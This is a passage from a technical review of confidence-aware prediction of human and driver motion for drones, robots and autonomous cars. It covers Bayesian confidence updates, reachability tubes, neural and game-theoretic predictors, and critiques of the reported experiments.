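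In the second, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. The drone with the running estimate almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person and took longer to reach the goal. The drone with the high fixed value presumably came too close because its forecasts ignored the detour. The low value's poor result is more surprising. It may be due to the random steps in the forecast, which would have led the drone to leave room around the person's current position but too little further along their route.

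In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then back to the start, which the drone did not know was a goal. The drone's closest distance to people was similar for all three versions, but the running estimate saved several seconds of travel because it let the drone plan efficiently during the two predictable legs and be careful during the third.

These results favour a changing coefficient over two extreme fixed ones. The test did not include a fixed coefficient of 1 or 2, which would have been harder to beat.

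The people in the recordings also could not react to the drone. Someone near a real drone might step aside, which would help avoid a collision, or turn suddenly to look at it, which the predictor would have to handle. Fisac and colleagues did fly a real drone around a person, but they compared the versions using the replays.

### Estimating the goal as well

A person who turns away from one goal may be heading for another. If the drone's model includes several goals, it can keep a joint belief over every combination of goal and coefficient and update that belief with Bayes' rule.

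Suppose one distant goal lies to the north and another to the east, and the four combinations of goal and coefficient start out equally probable. When the person takes a step east, the probability of the eastern goal combined with $\beta=10$ rises to 72 percent. If the drone had known only about the northern goal, the same step would have cut the probability of $\beta=10$ to under 4 percent. Joint inference avoids this false alarm because the drone can attribute the step to the eastern goal instead of lowering its confidence in the model.

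The drone can use simpler methods for other unknown quantities. Fisac and colleagues estimated walking speed with a running average and used the latest estimate in the confidence update. If a quantity takes a lot of computation to estimate, they suggest re-estimating it when confidence falls.

Joint inference can also hide a failure. Suppose the person in the example walks north-east, towards a third goal that the drone doesn't know about. Each step is 45 degrees off the direction of both known goals, so it slightly favours the high coefficient. After six steps, without smoothing, the belief in $\beta=10$ has risen from 50 to 78 percent. The high-confidence forecast for the next three seconds then has two clusters, one about 2.7 metres to the north and the other the same distance to the east. The person will be between them, more than four standard deviations from either. Adding the middle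 value of 4 would help, but its forecasts would still be about three standard deviations off.

### Cars, crowds and live people

Bajcsy applied the same method to simulated cars. When a car swerved around a pothole missing from the predictor's map, the forecast widened near the pothole and narrowed afterwards. In another simulation, a car turned onto an unmapped access road, much as the walkers had headed for a goal unknown to the predictor. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) uses a similar belief for the acceleration of highway vehicles. It recommends updating the belief frequently because a predictor may recognise a lane change late and be least accurate as it begins.

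Several people in a room also influence one another's movement. In *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018) left this influence out of the model and relied on the confidence estimate to compensate. When two people stepped around each other, their motion no longer matched the forecasts, so the forecasts widened and one of the two drones waited for a person to pass. The drones replanned every 50 to 300 milliseconds. Bajcsy and colleagues hypothesized that forecasts would widen whenever such interactions mattered. That may not always hold, because a person can depart from the model in a way that barely lowers confidence, as in the north-east example.

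The early systems could handle only one or two live people and slow robots. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) sped up the joint inference by following thousands of randomly sampled routes in parallel on a graphics processor. Their program produced about 125 forecasts per second for one person. With five people and 21 possible goals, it produced 11 per second, still faster than the robot replanned. The ground robot moved at up to 1.1 metres per second among people walking around a room.

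Lu and colleagues found that the robot was at first too cautious around several people, because the forecasts for them filled most of the free space. They fixed this by giving fast movement almost no probability whenever the camera detected that a person was standing still. The robot could then get through, but the fix brings back the problem of the parked car that pulls out, because the forecast treats it as very unlikely that a standing person will suddenly set off. Their planner also used a limit of 10 percent at each moment, ten times the limit for the drone.

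Lu and colleagues report near-misses and attribute them to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. People also often changed course in response to the robot, which made them harder to predict. The 2018 tests could not capture this effect because they replayed recorded walks. Lu and colleagues did not compare their robot with one that had a fixed coefficient, so their trial shows that the method can run quickly among live people but does not measure how much the confidence estimate improved safety.

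### Should a planner trust the exact probabilities?

A 1 percent limit makes sense only if the forecast's small probabilities are roughly right. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues argue in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) that they often aren't, because the formula for people's choices is hard to specify and the starting belief may be wrong. An error in either distorts the forecast, and the robot may then confidently make an unsafe plan.

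Their main example resembles the north-east walk. A robot's model contains two goals, and the person walks straight between them to a third. An ordinary Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the space between the two goals, and the robot collided with the person in simulation. That predictor estimated only the goal and kept the spread of each action fixed, so the collision does not directly test the confidence estimate. The arithmetic for the north-east walk suggests that a confidence coefficient might not have prevented it.

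The safest alternative is for the robot to avoid the person's whole forward reachable tube, which contains every state the person could pass through within the prediction horizon using a given set of actions. If that set includes every physically possible action, the robot may have nowhere left to go. In Bajcsy's version of the example, the robot had to leave the area.

Bansal and colleagues use the probabilities only to decide which actions to allow. They discard any action whose probability under the current belief is below a threshold $\delta$ and treat all the others as equally possible:

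$$\mathcal U=\{u : P(u\mid x,b)\ge\delta\}.$$

The method then computes every place the person could reach using the allowed actions. Each imagined step updates the belief, which changes the actions allowed at the next step.

In the north-east example, the starting belief assigns a probability of 0.23 to a step north, 0.23 to a step east and 0.14 to a step north-east. Only these three pass the threshold of 0.12 at the first step. All three count equally, so the tube covers the whole space between the goals, including the person's true route. The collision estimate gave that route almost no weight because multiplying several moderate probabilities produced a tiny number.

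This protection holds only if the belief assigns every action that is likely for the real person a probability above the threshold. The tube then contains every position that the person can reach through those actions. The belief's probabilities no longer have to be right, but they must still separate plausible actions from implausible ones. A threshold of 0.12 leaves out a person who turns back at the first step, while a threshold of 0.06 includes all eight directions at that step and brings back much of the full tube's extra caution.

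The planner also can no longer calculate a collision probability, so it cannot prefer a lower-risk path inside the tube to a higher-risk one. In the two-goal example, the robot using this method passed the person safely, and a trial with a small ground robot and a human participant had the same result. Both tests covered particular situations and did not provide an estimate of how often the method would fail.

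Bansal and colleagues used the same calculation to find how long a robot might take to regain confidence. The robot starts with a 10 percent belief that a person is walking straight and a 90 percent belief that they are moving at random. If the person walks straight, the first belief reaches 90 percent after 3.2 seconds. If they walk steadily 15 degrees off the expected line, it takes 11.2 seconds. A cautious robot could guard against both kinds of movement for 11.2 seconds before narrowing its margin.

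## A car that doubts a neural predictor at an intersection

The drone's predictor relied on a list of goals and a formula for how people walk towards them. Drivers also respond to lanes, stop signs and nearby cars. These influences are hard to write into a formula, so autonomous vehicles mostly use neural predictors that learn them from recordings. Nakamura and Bansal adapted the confidence estimate to such a predictor in 2022. A neural network has no rationality coefficient to lower, so they needed another way to represent low confidence in its predictions. They also needed a fast way to recompute where the other car could go whenever confidence changed.

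### Widening the forecast

Nakamura and Bansal tested their method on Trajectron++, a neural network introduced by Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020). It uses a map and the recent motion of a car and its neighbours to forecast the car's acceleration and steering rate in half-second steps over the next three seconds. Trajectron++ can output a separate Gaussian for each of 25 modes of behaviour, but the confidence method uses a single Gaussian per step, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.

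The vehicle divides this covariance by its confidence $\beta$, which is at most 1. The designer sets the lowest allowed $\beta$ according to how large a departure the vehicle should guard against. Nakamura and Bansal chose 0.03, which multiplies every standard deviation by $1/\sqrt{0.03}\approx5.8$.

After each action by the other driver, Bayes' rule updates $b$, the belief that the original Gaussian is the right one and not the widest. The drone's smoothing step then moves $b$ part of the way back to its starting value of 50 percent. The fraction of the way it moves is the reset probability. The vehicle gets its confidence by averaging the two values according to the current belief:

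$$\beta=0.03\,(1-b)+1\cdot b .$$

So although the belief covers only two values, the confidence can take any value between them, and the forecast widens gradually.

### How fast the belief moves

The speed is easiest to work out for a single action, such as acceleration. For an error of $e$ standard deviations and a lowest confidence of $\beta_{\text{low}}$, the likelihood ratio of failure to normal working is

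$$L(e)=\sqrt{\beta_{\text{low}}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta_{\text{low}})\,e^2}{2}\right).$$

With $\beta_{\text{low}}=0.03$, this is $0.173\exp(0.485e^2)$, where $e$ is the error. It equals 1 at an error of about 1.9, so only larger errors lower confidence. An error of 3 multiplies the odds of failure by 13.6, and an error of 4 multiplies them by about 400. A perfect forecast divides them by 5.8, the largest reduction possible from a single observation.

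That limit is $1/\sqrt{\beta_{\text{low}}}$, which is also the largest widening. Raising the lowest confidence therefore makes the widening milder but slows the recovery. The table compares three choices of the lowest confidence. Its last column shows how many good forecasts, each with an error of 0.5, it takes to bring the belief back above 50 percent after a long failure, assuming a reset probability of 0.05.

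| Lowest confidence | Largest widening | Error that leaves the belief unchanged | Most that one forecast can restore | Good forecasts to pass 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5.8 times | 1.9 | 5.8 times | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 times | 1.6 | 3.2 times | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 times | 1.3 | 1.8 times | 6 |

Nakamura and Bansal likewise found that confidence returned more slowly when they set the low value higher. When the two Gaussians have similar widths, a small error is nearly equally probable under both, so a good forecast provides little evidence.

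The vehicle observes acceleration and steering rate together, so its confidence in the predictor recovers faster. A perfect forecast of both divides the odds of failure by 33, instead of the 5.8 for one alone. But an accurate forecast of one action can mask a bad forecast of the other. If the acceleration error is 3 and the steering error is 0.5, the odds of failure grow by a factor of only 2.7. Starting from high confidence with a reset probability of 0.05, the vehicle's confidence would take four such observations to fall below 50 percent, compared with two if it tracked acceleration alone.

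### The reference error run with a reset step

The table shows one action during the reference error run, with a lowest confidence of 0.03 and an illustrative reset probability of 0.05. Time starts at the first large error.

| Time (s) | Error | Belief in the predictor | Confidence β | Spread multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.2 |
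| 0.5 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 5.5 |
| 2.0 and 2.5 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.1 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

One second after the first large error, the forecast is nearly five times its normal width. A vehicle at 21 metres per second travels 21 metres in that time. The width is almost back to normal one second after the first good forecast.

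Without the reset step, the vehicle's belief that the predictor works would fall below 50 percent only after nineteen large errors in a row, which take 9.5 seconds. The reset step prevents this delay by keeping the probabilities of failure and of normal operation each at 2.5 percent or more before every observation. The vehicle therefore recovers from a one-minute failure as quickly as from a three-second one. If it started from even odds and never reset its belief, it would need ten good forecasts to undo the effect of six large errors.

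A smaller reset probability slows both changes. At 0.01, the belief is 0.92, 0.45 and 0.06 after the first three large errors, and it takes four good forecasts instead of three for the belief to pass 0.5.

The averaging formula also delays the widening. After the first large error, the belief in failure is already 30 percent, but the spread has grown by only a fifth. The usual way to combine two Gaussians with the same mean is to average their variances, weighted by the belief, which would make the forecast 3.3 times its normal width at that point. The forecast would then narrow more slowly. At 4.0 seconds it would still be 2.6 times its normal width, compared with 1.1 in the table.

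Persistent moderate errors are harder for this update to detect than brief large ones. If every error were 2 instead of 3, the belief would take twelve observations, or six seconds, to fall below 50 percent. If every error were 1.5, all in the same direction, the belief would stay at about 97 percent indefinitely. A driver who always accelerates 1.5 standard deviations harder than forecast is not behaving as the predictor expects, but the update can't detect this pattern because it scores each error separately and ignores its direction.

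### From confidence to a forward reachable tube

Nakamura and Bansal turn the widened Gaussian into firm limits on the other driver's actions. For each action, they keep a central interval, $[\mu-\delta,\ \mu+\delta]$, that holds a chosen share of the probability. They also cap acceleration at 10 m/s² and steering rate at 2 radians per second to keep the limits realistic. The planner uses these limits to find the other car's forward reachable tube, which contains the positions it could reach over the next three seconds. The vehicle must keep its centre at least 4.5 metres from every position in the tube.

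Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a standard method from control theory, computes such a tube by finding a value for every state. A function $\ell(x)$ is zero or negative only at the other car's starting state, with a small margin around it. The value $V(x,\tau)$ is the lowest value of $\ell$ among all the states from which the driver could have reached $x$ by time $\tau$. The tube consists of the states where $V$ is zero or negative. The value satisfies

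$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau}+\max_{u}\,\nabla V\cdot f(x,u),\ \ \ell(x)-V\right\}=0,$$

where $f(x,u)$ gives the car's motion under action $u$, and the maximum runs over the allowed actions. The first term spreads the reachable area outwards as time passes, and the second keeps every state that was reachable earlier.

Solving this equation on a grid takes too long to repeat whenever confidence changes. Nakamura and Bansal instead solve it in advance for a range of limits. They add the limits to the variables that describe the car, as "virtual" states that stay constant over the three seconds. To keep the number of variables down, they specify the limits only at the start and end of the forecast and draw a straight line between them. The problem then has 14 dimensions, so a grid with 50 points in each would need about $6\times10^{23}$ points. Grid methods rarely go beyond six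 dimensions.

Nakamura and Bansal used DeepReach, a program that trains a neural network to satisfy the equation instead of storing values on a grid. They trained one network before the car drives and used it for all their scenes. On the road, the vehicle enters the current speed and limits into the network and gets the matching tube in 0.0037 seconds, during which a car at 21 metres per second moves about 8 centimetres. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) used the same approach for other changes, such as a loss of control authority or a stronger disturbance.

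For a rough comparison, Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, computed reachable sets from scratch for a small simulated vehicle whose dynamics were partly unknown. The full set took 0.457 seconds on an ordinary processor, in which time a car at 21 metres per second travels nearly 10 metres. Computing only how far the vehicle could move in one direction, such as towards the robot, took 0.154 seconds. The method needs no training, but this shortcut saves time only when computing one or two directions.

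The trained network that makes the query fast satisfies the equation only approximately, so its tube can miss states that the driver could reach. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) addresses this kind of problem for safety filters, which override a planner's unsafe actions. It verifies neural filters that use a belief about the other person. In a simulated encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian, the verification certified a filter that rejected fewer of the planner's actions than a standard statistical method did.

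### A narrow band of allowed actions

The tube's size depends heavily on how much of the predicted probability the limits include, and Nakamura and Bansal included only the central 7.5 percent. At full confidence, this allows actions within about 0.09 standard deviations of the original Gaussian's mean, and at the lowest confidence, within 0.54. Even at the lowest confidence, a driver whose actions followed the original Gaussian would have a 59 percent chance of exceeding the limits on any given action.

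Suppose the predictor's standard deviation for acceleration is 1 m/s². A driver who holds the most extreme allowed acceleration for three seconds ends up 0.4 metres from the mean forecast at full confidence and 2.4 metres from it at the lowest confidence. A driver who accelerates 2 m/s² harder than forecast for the same three seconds ends up 9 metres from it, which is outside the tube even after the planner adds its 4.5 metres.

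Nakamura and Bansal say they chose the threshold to make their tubes similar in size to the ones in the Trajectron++ paper, which came from random sampling. Narrower limits make some sense for a tube, because it includes every position the driver could reach by holding an extreme action for the full three seconds, while randomly sampled actions partly cancel out. In the example, holding an acceleration error of one standard deviation moves the car 4.5 metres, but drawing a new error every half second typically moves it 2.1 metres. A tube would match that smaller spread with limits of 0.47 standard deviations, or the central 36 percent, so cancellation alone does not justify going as low as 7.5 percent.

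A conventional choice such as 95 percent would instead make the tube too wide at the lowest confidence. Its limits would be 11 standard deviations from the mean, beyond the 10 m/s² cap in this example. The tube would then include nearly everything the other car could physically do, and the vehicle might brake for any driver who deviated from the prediction.

### Two scenes from recorded traffic

Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving that gives each car's position every half second. In both, the autonomous vehicle approaches an intersection at 21 metres per second. Its planner follows the lane at constant speed until the path for the next three seconds crosses the area the vehicle must avoid. The vehicle then brakes to stop before the intersection. If it no longer has room to stop, it brakes as hard as it can, at 10 m/s².

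In the first scene, a car makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane, and Trajectron++ fails in the same way as the predictor in the parked-car example. Confidence rises slightly while the car is still, falls sharply when the turn begins, and returns once the predictor recognises the manoeuvre. In the second scene, a driver who should yield moves past a stop sign too early. Trajectron++ predicts that this car will stay stopped because the cars around it do. Their behaviour usually improves the forecast, but in this case it makes the forecast worse. Confidence drops as soon as the car moves.

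The distances below come from the 2023 revision, and the braking figures follow from them and the starting speed.

| Scene | Confidence tracking | Distance to the stop line when the vehicle detects the conflict | Braking needed to stop at the line | Stopping point at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-turn | Yes | 52.46 m | 4.2 m/s² | 30.4 m before the line |
| U-turn | No | 10.49 m | 21.0 m/s² | 11.6 m past the line |
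| Stop sign | Yes | 47.8 m | 4.6 m/s² | 25.8 m before the line |
| Stop sign | No | 5.83 m | 37.8 m/s² | 16.2 m past the line |

Full braking from 21 metres per second takes 22 metres, so the vehicle without confidence tracking could not stop in time in either scene. It would cross the line at about 15 metres per second in the first scene and 18 in the second, which is consistent with the collisions Nakamura and Bansal report in both. With confidence tracking, the vehicle can stop at the line with firm but ordinary braking. Even on a wet road that limited braking to 5 m/s², it would need 44 metres and could still stop in time.

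The gain is 42 metres in both scenes, or two seconds of driving and four observations. Observations come every half second, so a detection can only shift in steps of 10.5 metres. The first version of the paper gave 37.3 metres for the stop-sign scene with confidence tracking, one step later than the revision. Stopping at the line from there would have required braking at 5.9 m/s².

With full braking, the vehicle could have detected the U-turn 1.4 seconds later, or the other driver 1.2 seconds later, and still stopped at the line. In practice, processing sensor data and applying the brakes would use up part of that margin, but the simple planner ignores these delays.

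### What the vehicle without confidence tracking was missing

The test compared confidence tracking with a very narrow forecast. The vehicle without tracking always used limits of 0.09 standard deviations, so it planned around nearly a single predicted path. A planner that always kept the central 50 percent of the predicted distribution would use limits of 0.67 standard deviations, which is wider than the 0.54 that the tracking vehicle used when it trusted the predictor least. With the same mean forecasts, such a planner would have detected both conflicts at least as early without estimating confidence.

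The advantage of tracking confidence over always keeping wide margins should therefore be that the vehicle can drive normally while forecasts are good. This advantage can't be measured from two scenes chosen because the predictor fails in them. Nakamura and Bansal also set the lowest confidence and the probability threshold by hand, and did not report how often the method would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

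Even a calibrated predictor will trigger some false alarms. In the single-action example, one error above 3.3 standard deviations lowers the belief from its normal level to below 50 percent. A calibrated predictor makes such an error about once in 940 observations, or every eight minutes for each car and every 24 seconds for a vehicle tracking twenty cars. Most of these false alarms would have no effect, because a belief of 50 percent widens the forecast by only 1.4 times and the planner brakes only if the tube crosses its path. But real errors are often larger than the predictor's Gaussian implies, and the consequences of the resulting braking depend on traffic that these scenes do not include.

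The other cars followed their recorded paths and could not respond to the autonomous vehicle. A real driver making a U-turn might stop or hurry to finish on seeing a car approach at 21 metres per second. The planner could only brake, although steering around the other car might have prevented some collisions. Nakamura and Bansal chose this planner to focus on the forecasts, and they left reactive drivers and groups of people for later research.

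Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested permanent widening in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*. They multiplied the covariances from Trajectron++ by fixed factors between 1/4 and 5 and drove a simulated car in many scenes with traffic that reacted to it. The car's overall driving score, where 1 is best, was 0.56 with the original forecasts, 0.43 with the covariances multiplied by four, and 0.47 with them multiplied by five. The time to collision, which measures how close the car came to hitting something, showed no clear trend. Permanent widening made driving worse without making it measurably safer, which is a reason to widen only when the predictor is failing.

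The same experiment also casts doubt on widening as a remedy. Shah and colleagues observed that Trajectron++ sometimes missed a plausible manoeuvre, such as a right turn by a car behind, so the planner avoided the wrong places. Widening does not move the centre of the forecast. It only multiplies the predicted spread, so a tiny standard deviation is still small when multiplied by 5.8. The results do not rule out a benefit from temporary widening, because the experiment used constant scaling and widened the spread by at most 2.2 times. Shah and colleagues had also trained the predictor on a different set of recordings from the one they tested it on.

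### Two later alternatives

In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with five possible paths for each nearby car from a neural predictor. Their planner then adjusts the probabilities of those paths by assuming that every driver, including itself, chooses a good response to the others. For each car, the planner uses a two-way Bayesian belief to compare the adjusted forecast with the original. When confidence in the adjusted forecast is low, the planner weakens the adjustment and relies more on the neural predictor, whereas low confidence in Nakamura and Bansal's method makes the vehicle rely less on the predictor.

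Both forecasts use a Gaussian of the same width, so the likelihood ratio depends only on how far each one misses. If the adjusted forecast misses by $d_1$ standard deviations and the original by $d_2$, the odds in favour of the adjusted forecast are multiplied by $e^{(d_2^2-d_1^2)/2}$. For example, if the adjusted forecast misses by 1 and the original by 2, the odds are multiplied by 4.5. Because this belief only compares the two models, it can't detect that both are failing. If both miss by 4, the factor is 1 and confidence does not change.

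Distelzweig and colleagues tested the confidence estimate more broadly by running simulations with and without it, in traffic that was controlled by a learned model and reacted to the vehicle. The estimate improved the time-to-collision score in both 30 difficult lane-change scenes and a set of ordinary scenes, with a larger gain in the lane changes. The other parts of the driving score showed no consistent trend. Their full planner scored 11 percent higher in the lane changes than a simpler planner choosing from the same candidate paths, but the two planners differ mostly in ways unrelated to confidence.

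Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, do not use a neural network to predict what the other driver will do. Starting from an initial guess, they compute the smallest ellipse that contains the accelerations the driver has used so far. They assume that the driver's future accelerations will stay within this ellipse, and use it to compute where the other car could go. If the driver's acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the autonomous vehicle enlarges the ellipse to include it. The vehicle plans a normal path and a cautious backup together, so that it can switch between them without a sudden manoeuvre. Yang and colleagues tested this method in simulations and with real vehicles.

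This method avoids the problem of a wrong mean, because an ellipse that includes one hard left turn will allow for another. It can't allow for the first one unless the initial guess is broad enough to include it. Each new ellipse also contains the old one, so if a driver swerves once, the vehicle keeps the wider margin for as long as it tracks them.

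## Merging with a driver who may or may not give way

A car joining a busy roundabout usually needs another driver to make room. If it guards against everything that driver could do, including speeding up to close the gap, it may never enter. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* calls this the freezing robot problem. In a complicated enough scene, a planner judges every path unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. The paper's remedy is for the robot to expect people to cooperate. But a car that counts on cooperation can pull out in front of someone who hasn't noticed it.

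In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) let the car count on cooperation only while the other driver's behaviour fits a model of cooperative driving. They applied the idea to a safety monitor, software that takes over the controls from the planner only when a collision is close.

### The backward reachable tube

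The monitor uses a backward reachable tube to detect when it is almost too late to act. The tube contains every state from which the merging car cannot rule out a collision within two seconds, however well it reacts. A state consists of five numbers: the other car's position (two numbers) and heading relative to the merging car, and the speeds of both cars.

The calculation treats the encounter as a game in which the car tries to avoid a collision and the other driver tries to cause one. A function $\ell(x)$ is zero or negative wherever the cars collide. The value $V$ is the lowest $\ell$ reached if both play as well as they can, and the tube consists of the states where $V$ is zero or negative. The equation for $V$ has the same form as the one for Nakamura and Bansal's forward reachable tube, but with $\max_{u_R}\min_{u_H}$ in place of the maximum over one driver's actions, where $u_R$ is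 the car's action and $u_H$ is the human driver's.

Suppose the car has just merged and another driver is approaching from behind, 4 metres per second faster. Both can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². If both do, the gap shrinks by 8 metres in two seconds, so the tube contains every gap below 8 metres. If the driver were certain to brake at 1 m/s² or more, the car could accelerate and stop the gap from shrinking within one second, after losing at most 2 metres. The tube would then contain only gaps below 2 metres. A forward reachable tube does not account for the car's ability to react. If the car planned to hold its speed, it would need a gap of 14 metres to stay clear of everywhere the driver could reach in two seconds.

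The planner drives freely while the state is outside the tube. At the tube's edge, the safety controller overrides it with the best action against the driver's worst possible action, which in this example is full acceleration. The monitor therefore works with any planner. The planner used in the tests was rather aggressive because it always assumed that the other driver would adapt to it.

The tube protects only against collisions within its two-second horizon. It excludes a gap of 9 metres, from which the worst-case driver would hit the car after 2.25 seconds.

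### Leaders and followers

Tian and colleagues shrink the tube by leaving out actions that the other driver is unlikely to take. They model the driver using a Stackelberg game, in which one player leads and the other responds. A human follower sees the autonomous car's plan and chooses a good response, such as slowing down to let it in. A human leader chooses first, for instance to hold speed, and expects the car to adapt by waiting.

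The driver's score $R_H$ combines speed, comfort, progress, staying on the usual path and avoiding a collision. Tian and colleagues learned the weights from recorded driving. They then used the Boltzmann model from the drone research to turn scores into probabilities:

$$P(\mathbf u_H\mid x;\text{follow},\beta)\propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\mathbf u_H,\mathbf u_R)},\qquad P(\mathbf u_H\mid x;\text{lead},\beta)\propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\mathbf u_H,\mathbf u_R^*(\mathbf u_H))}.$$

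Here $\mathbf u_H$ is the driver's sequence of actions over two seconds, $\mathbf u_R$ is the car's plan, and $\mathbf u_R^*(\mathbf u_H)$ is the car's best response if the driver leads. The coefficient $\beta$ is again the model confidence. Since a driver has infinitely many possible sequences, the car compares a finite set of plausible acceleration and steering profiles.

Some planners fix in advance who adapts to whom. The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes the vehicle's role as a yes-or-no input. In the planner by Distelzweig and colleagues, the order of updates sets the role. The predicted drivers adapt to the vehicle if the planner updates the vehicle's plan first, and the vehicle adapts to them if the planner updates it last. Updating it last caused a significant drop in performance.

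### Inferring role and confidence together

Tian and colleagues' car keeps a joint belief over the two roles and three values of $\beta$ (0.1, 1 and 20). It applies Bayes' rule to the six combinations, using both cars' actions over the last two seconds.

In a made-up example, the driver has four options in each two-second period. For a follower, slowing down scores highest, holding speed scores slightly lower (by 0.2), and speeding up or drifting across the lane scores much lower (by 1). For a leader, holding speed scores highest, speeding up scores slightly lower, and slowing down or drifting scores much lower. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

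| Driver's action | Follower, β = 20 | Follower, β = 1 | Leader, β = 20 | Leader, β = 1 | Either role, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 0.98 | 0.39 | Almost 0 | 0.14 | About 0.25 |
| Holds speed | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.39 | About 0.25 |
| Speeds up | Almost 0 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.32 | About 0.25 |
| Drifts across the lane | Almost 0 | 0.14 | Almost 0 | 0.14 | About 0.25 |

If all six combinations start out equally probable and the driver slows down for two periods, the car assigns 94 percent to the driver being a follower and 76 percent to $\beta=20$. It gives speeding up and drifting less than 5 percent each. If the driver then drifts across the lane, which is unlikely under either role, the probability of $\beta=20$ falls to about one in 28 million, and the probabilities of speeding up and drifting each return to about 20 percent.

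Confidence would recover slowly. The update carries the old belief forward without the smoothing step that Fisac and colleagues used, so the driver in the example would have to slow down for another eighteen periods, or 36 seconds, before $\beta=20$ became the most probable value again, which is longer than most merges last. If the car updated more often than every two seconds, its confidence would change faster, but partly because its windows overlap and it counts the same actions several times.

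Using only three values of $\beta$ can also make the car too cautious. A follower whose true coefficient was 5 would speed up in about 0.5 percent of periods. Over time the car's belief would settle on $\beta=1$, the closest of the three values, which gives a 14 percent chance of speeding up in each period.

### From belief to tube

The car averages the six forecasts, weighted by its belief, and drops every sequence with a probability of 0.001 or less. It then finds the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate that occur at any moment in the remaining sequences. These values become the limits on the other driver in the collision game.

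Using only the extremes is cautious because if one remaining sequence includes brief acceleration near the end, the tube allows for that acceleration throughout the two seconds. The cutoff also depends on how many sequences the car compares. If it compared 1,000 equally probable sequences, none would pass.

Because the state has only five numbers, Tian and colleagues could compute tubes in advance for many sets of limits. While driving, the car looks up the tube that matches the current limits. When belief moves to $\beta=0.1$, nearly every sequence becomes about equally probable, so the limits widen towards everything the driver could physically do and the car again uses the full worst-case tube.

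### Simulated merges

Tian and colleagues compared their monitor with one that always used the full tube. The car met three kinds of simulated driver: one who followed the game closely, one who followed it noisily, and an "unmodelled" one who ignored the car and held the controls constant, as a distracted person might. Each row below covers 20 interactions. The car had no collisions while using either monitor.

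| Setting | Driver | Override rate, full tube | Override rate, adaptive tube | Gain in the car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Roundabout | Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Roundabout | Unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway | Modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24% |
| Highway | Noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 15% |
| Highway | Unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

The override rate measures how often the safety controller was in control. Tian and colleagues define it as an average number of time steps but discuss it as a percentage. Either way, the adaptive monitor intervened about a fifth as often as the full monitor when a modelled driver approached the roundabout, and almost exactly as often as the full monitor when the driver was distracted.

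Zero collisions in 20 interactions is limited evidence of safety, because it is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14 percent. The unmodelled driver was also easy to detect. A driver who starts to give way and then changes their mind would be a harder test, because the early cooperation would already have shrunk the tube.

### Removing the confidence estimate or the game

Tian and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the confidence estimate, the car still inferred whether the driver was leading or following but had to assume that one of the two was true. Against the distracted driver in the roundabout, its override rate fell from 41.7 to 11.3, and its collision figure rose from 0 to 25. They describe the collision figure as a percentage, so 25 would mean 5 collisions if this test also had 20 interactions. If the confidence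 estimate made no difference, all five collisions would occur in the version without it only about 2 percent of the time.

The other test kept the confidence estimate but replaced the game with a model of a driver who ignores the car. Although the drivers in the test responded to the car sensibly and predictably, the monitor's confidence stayed low and it used the full set of possible actions. It caused no collisions, but its override rate was 24.7, compared with 4.7 for the complete method and 23.3 for the monitor that always used the full tube.

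Low confidence may reflect a gap in the model more than unusual behavior by the driver, as it did with the walkers who went around the spilled coffee. These drivers slowed down to let the car in, which the simpler model did not account for, so waiting for them to become more predictable would not help. If confidence is low around many ordinary drivers in the same situation, the developer should look for something missing from the model.

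### How much depends on the simulated drivers

In Distelzweig and colleagues' lane-change scenes, which planner scored higher depended on how the simulated traffic was controlled. When a learned model of human driving controlled the other cars, their planner scored 70, an 11 percent lead over the 63 scored by the simpler planner, which assumes that other cars keep a constant velocity. When a basic car-following formula controlled the traffic instead, their planner scored 81 and the simpler one scored 84.

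Tian and colleagues' simulated drivers followed the same game model that the monitor used to interpret them, which favours the monitor. The more recent *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) has a similar limit, because the drivers in its 500 merges and 500 intersection crossings reacted predictably to the car's attempts to test their intentions.

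### Two hundred recorded interactions

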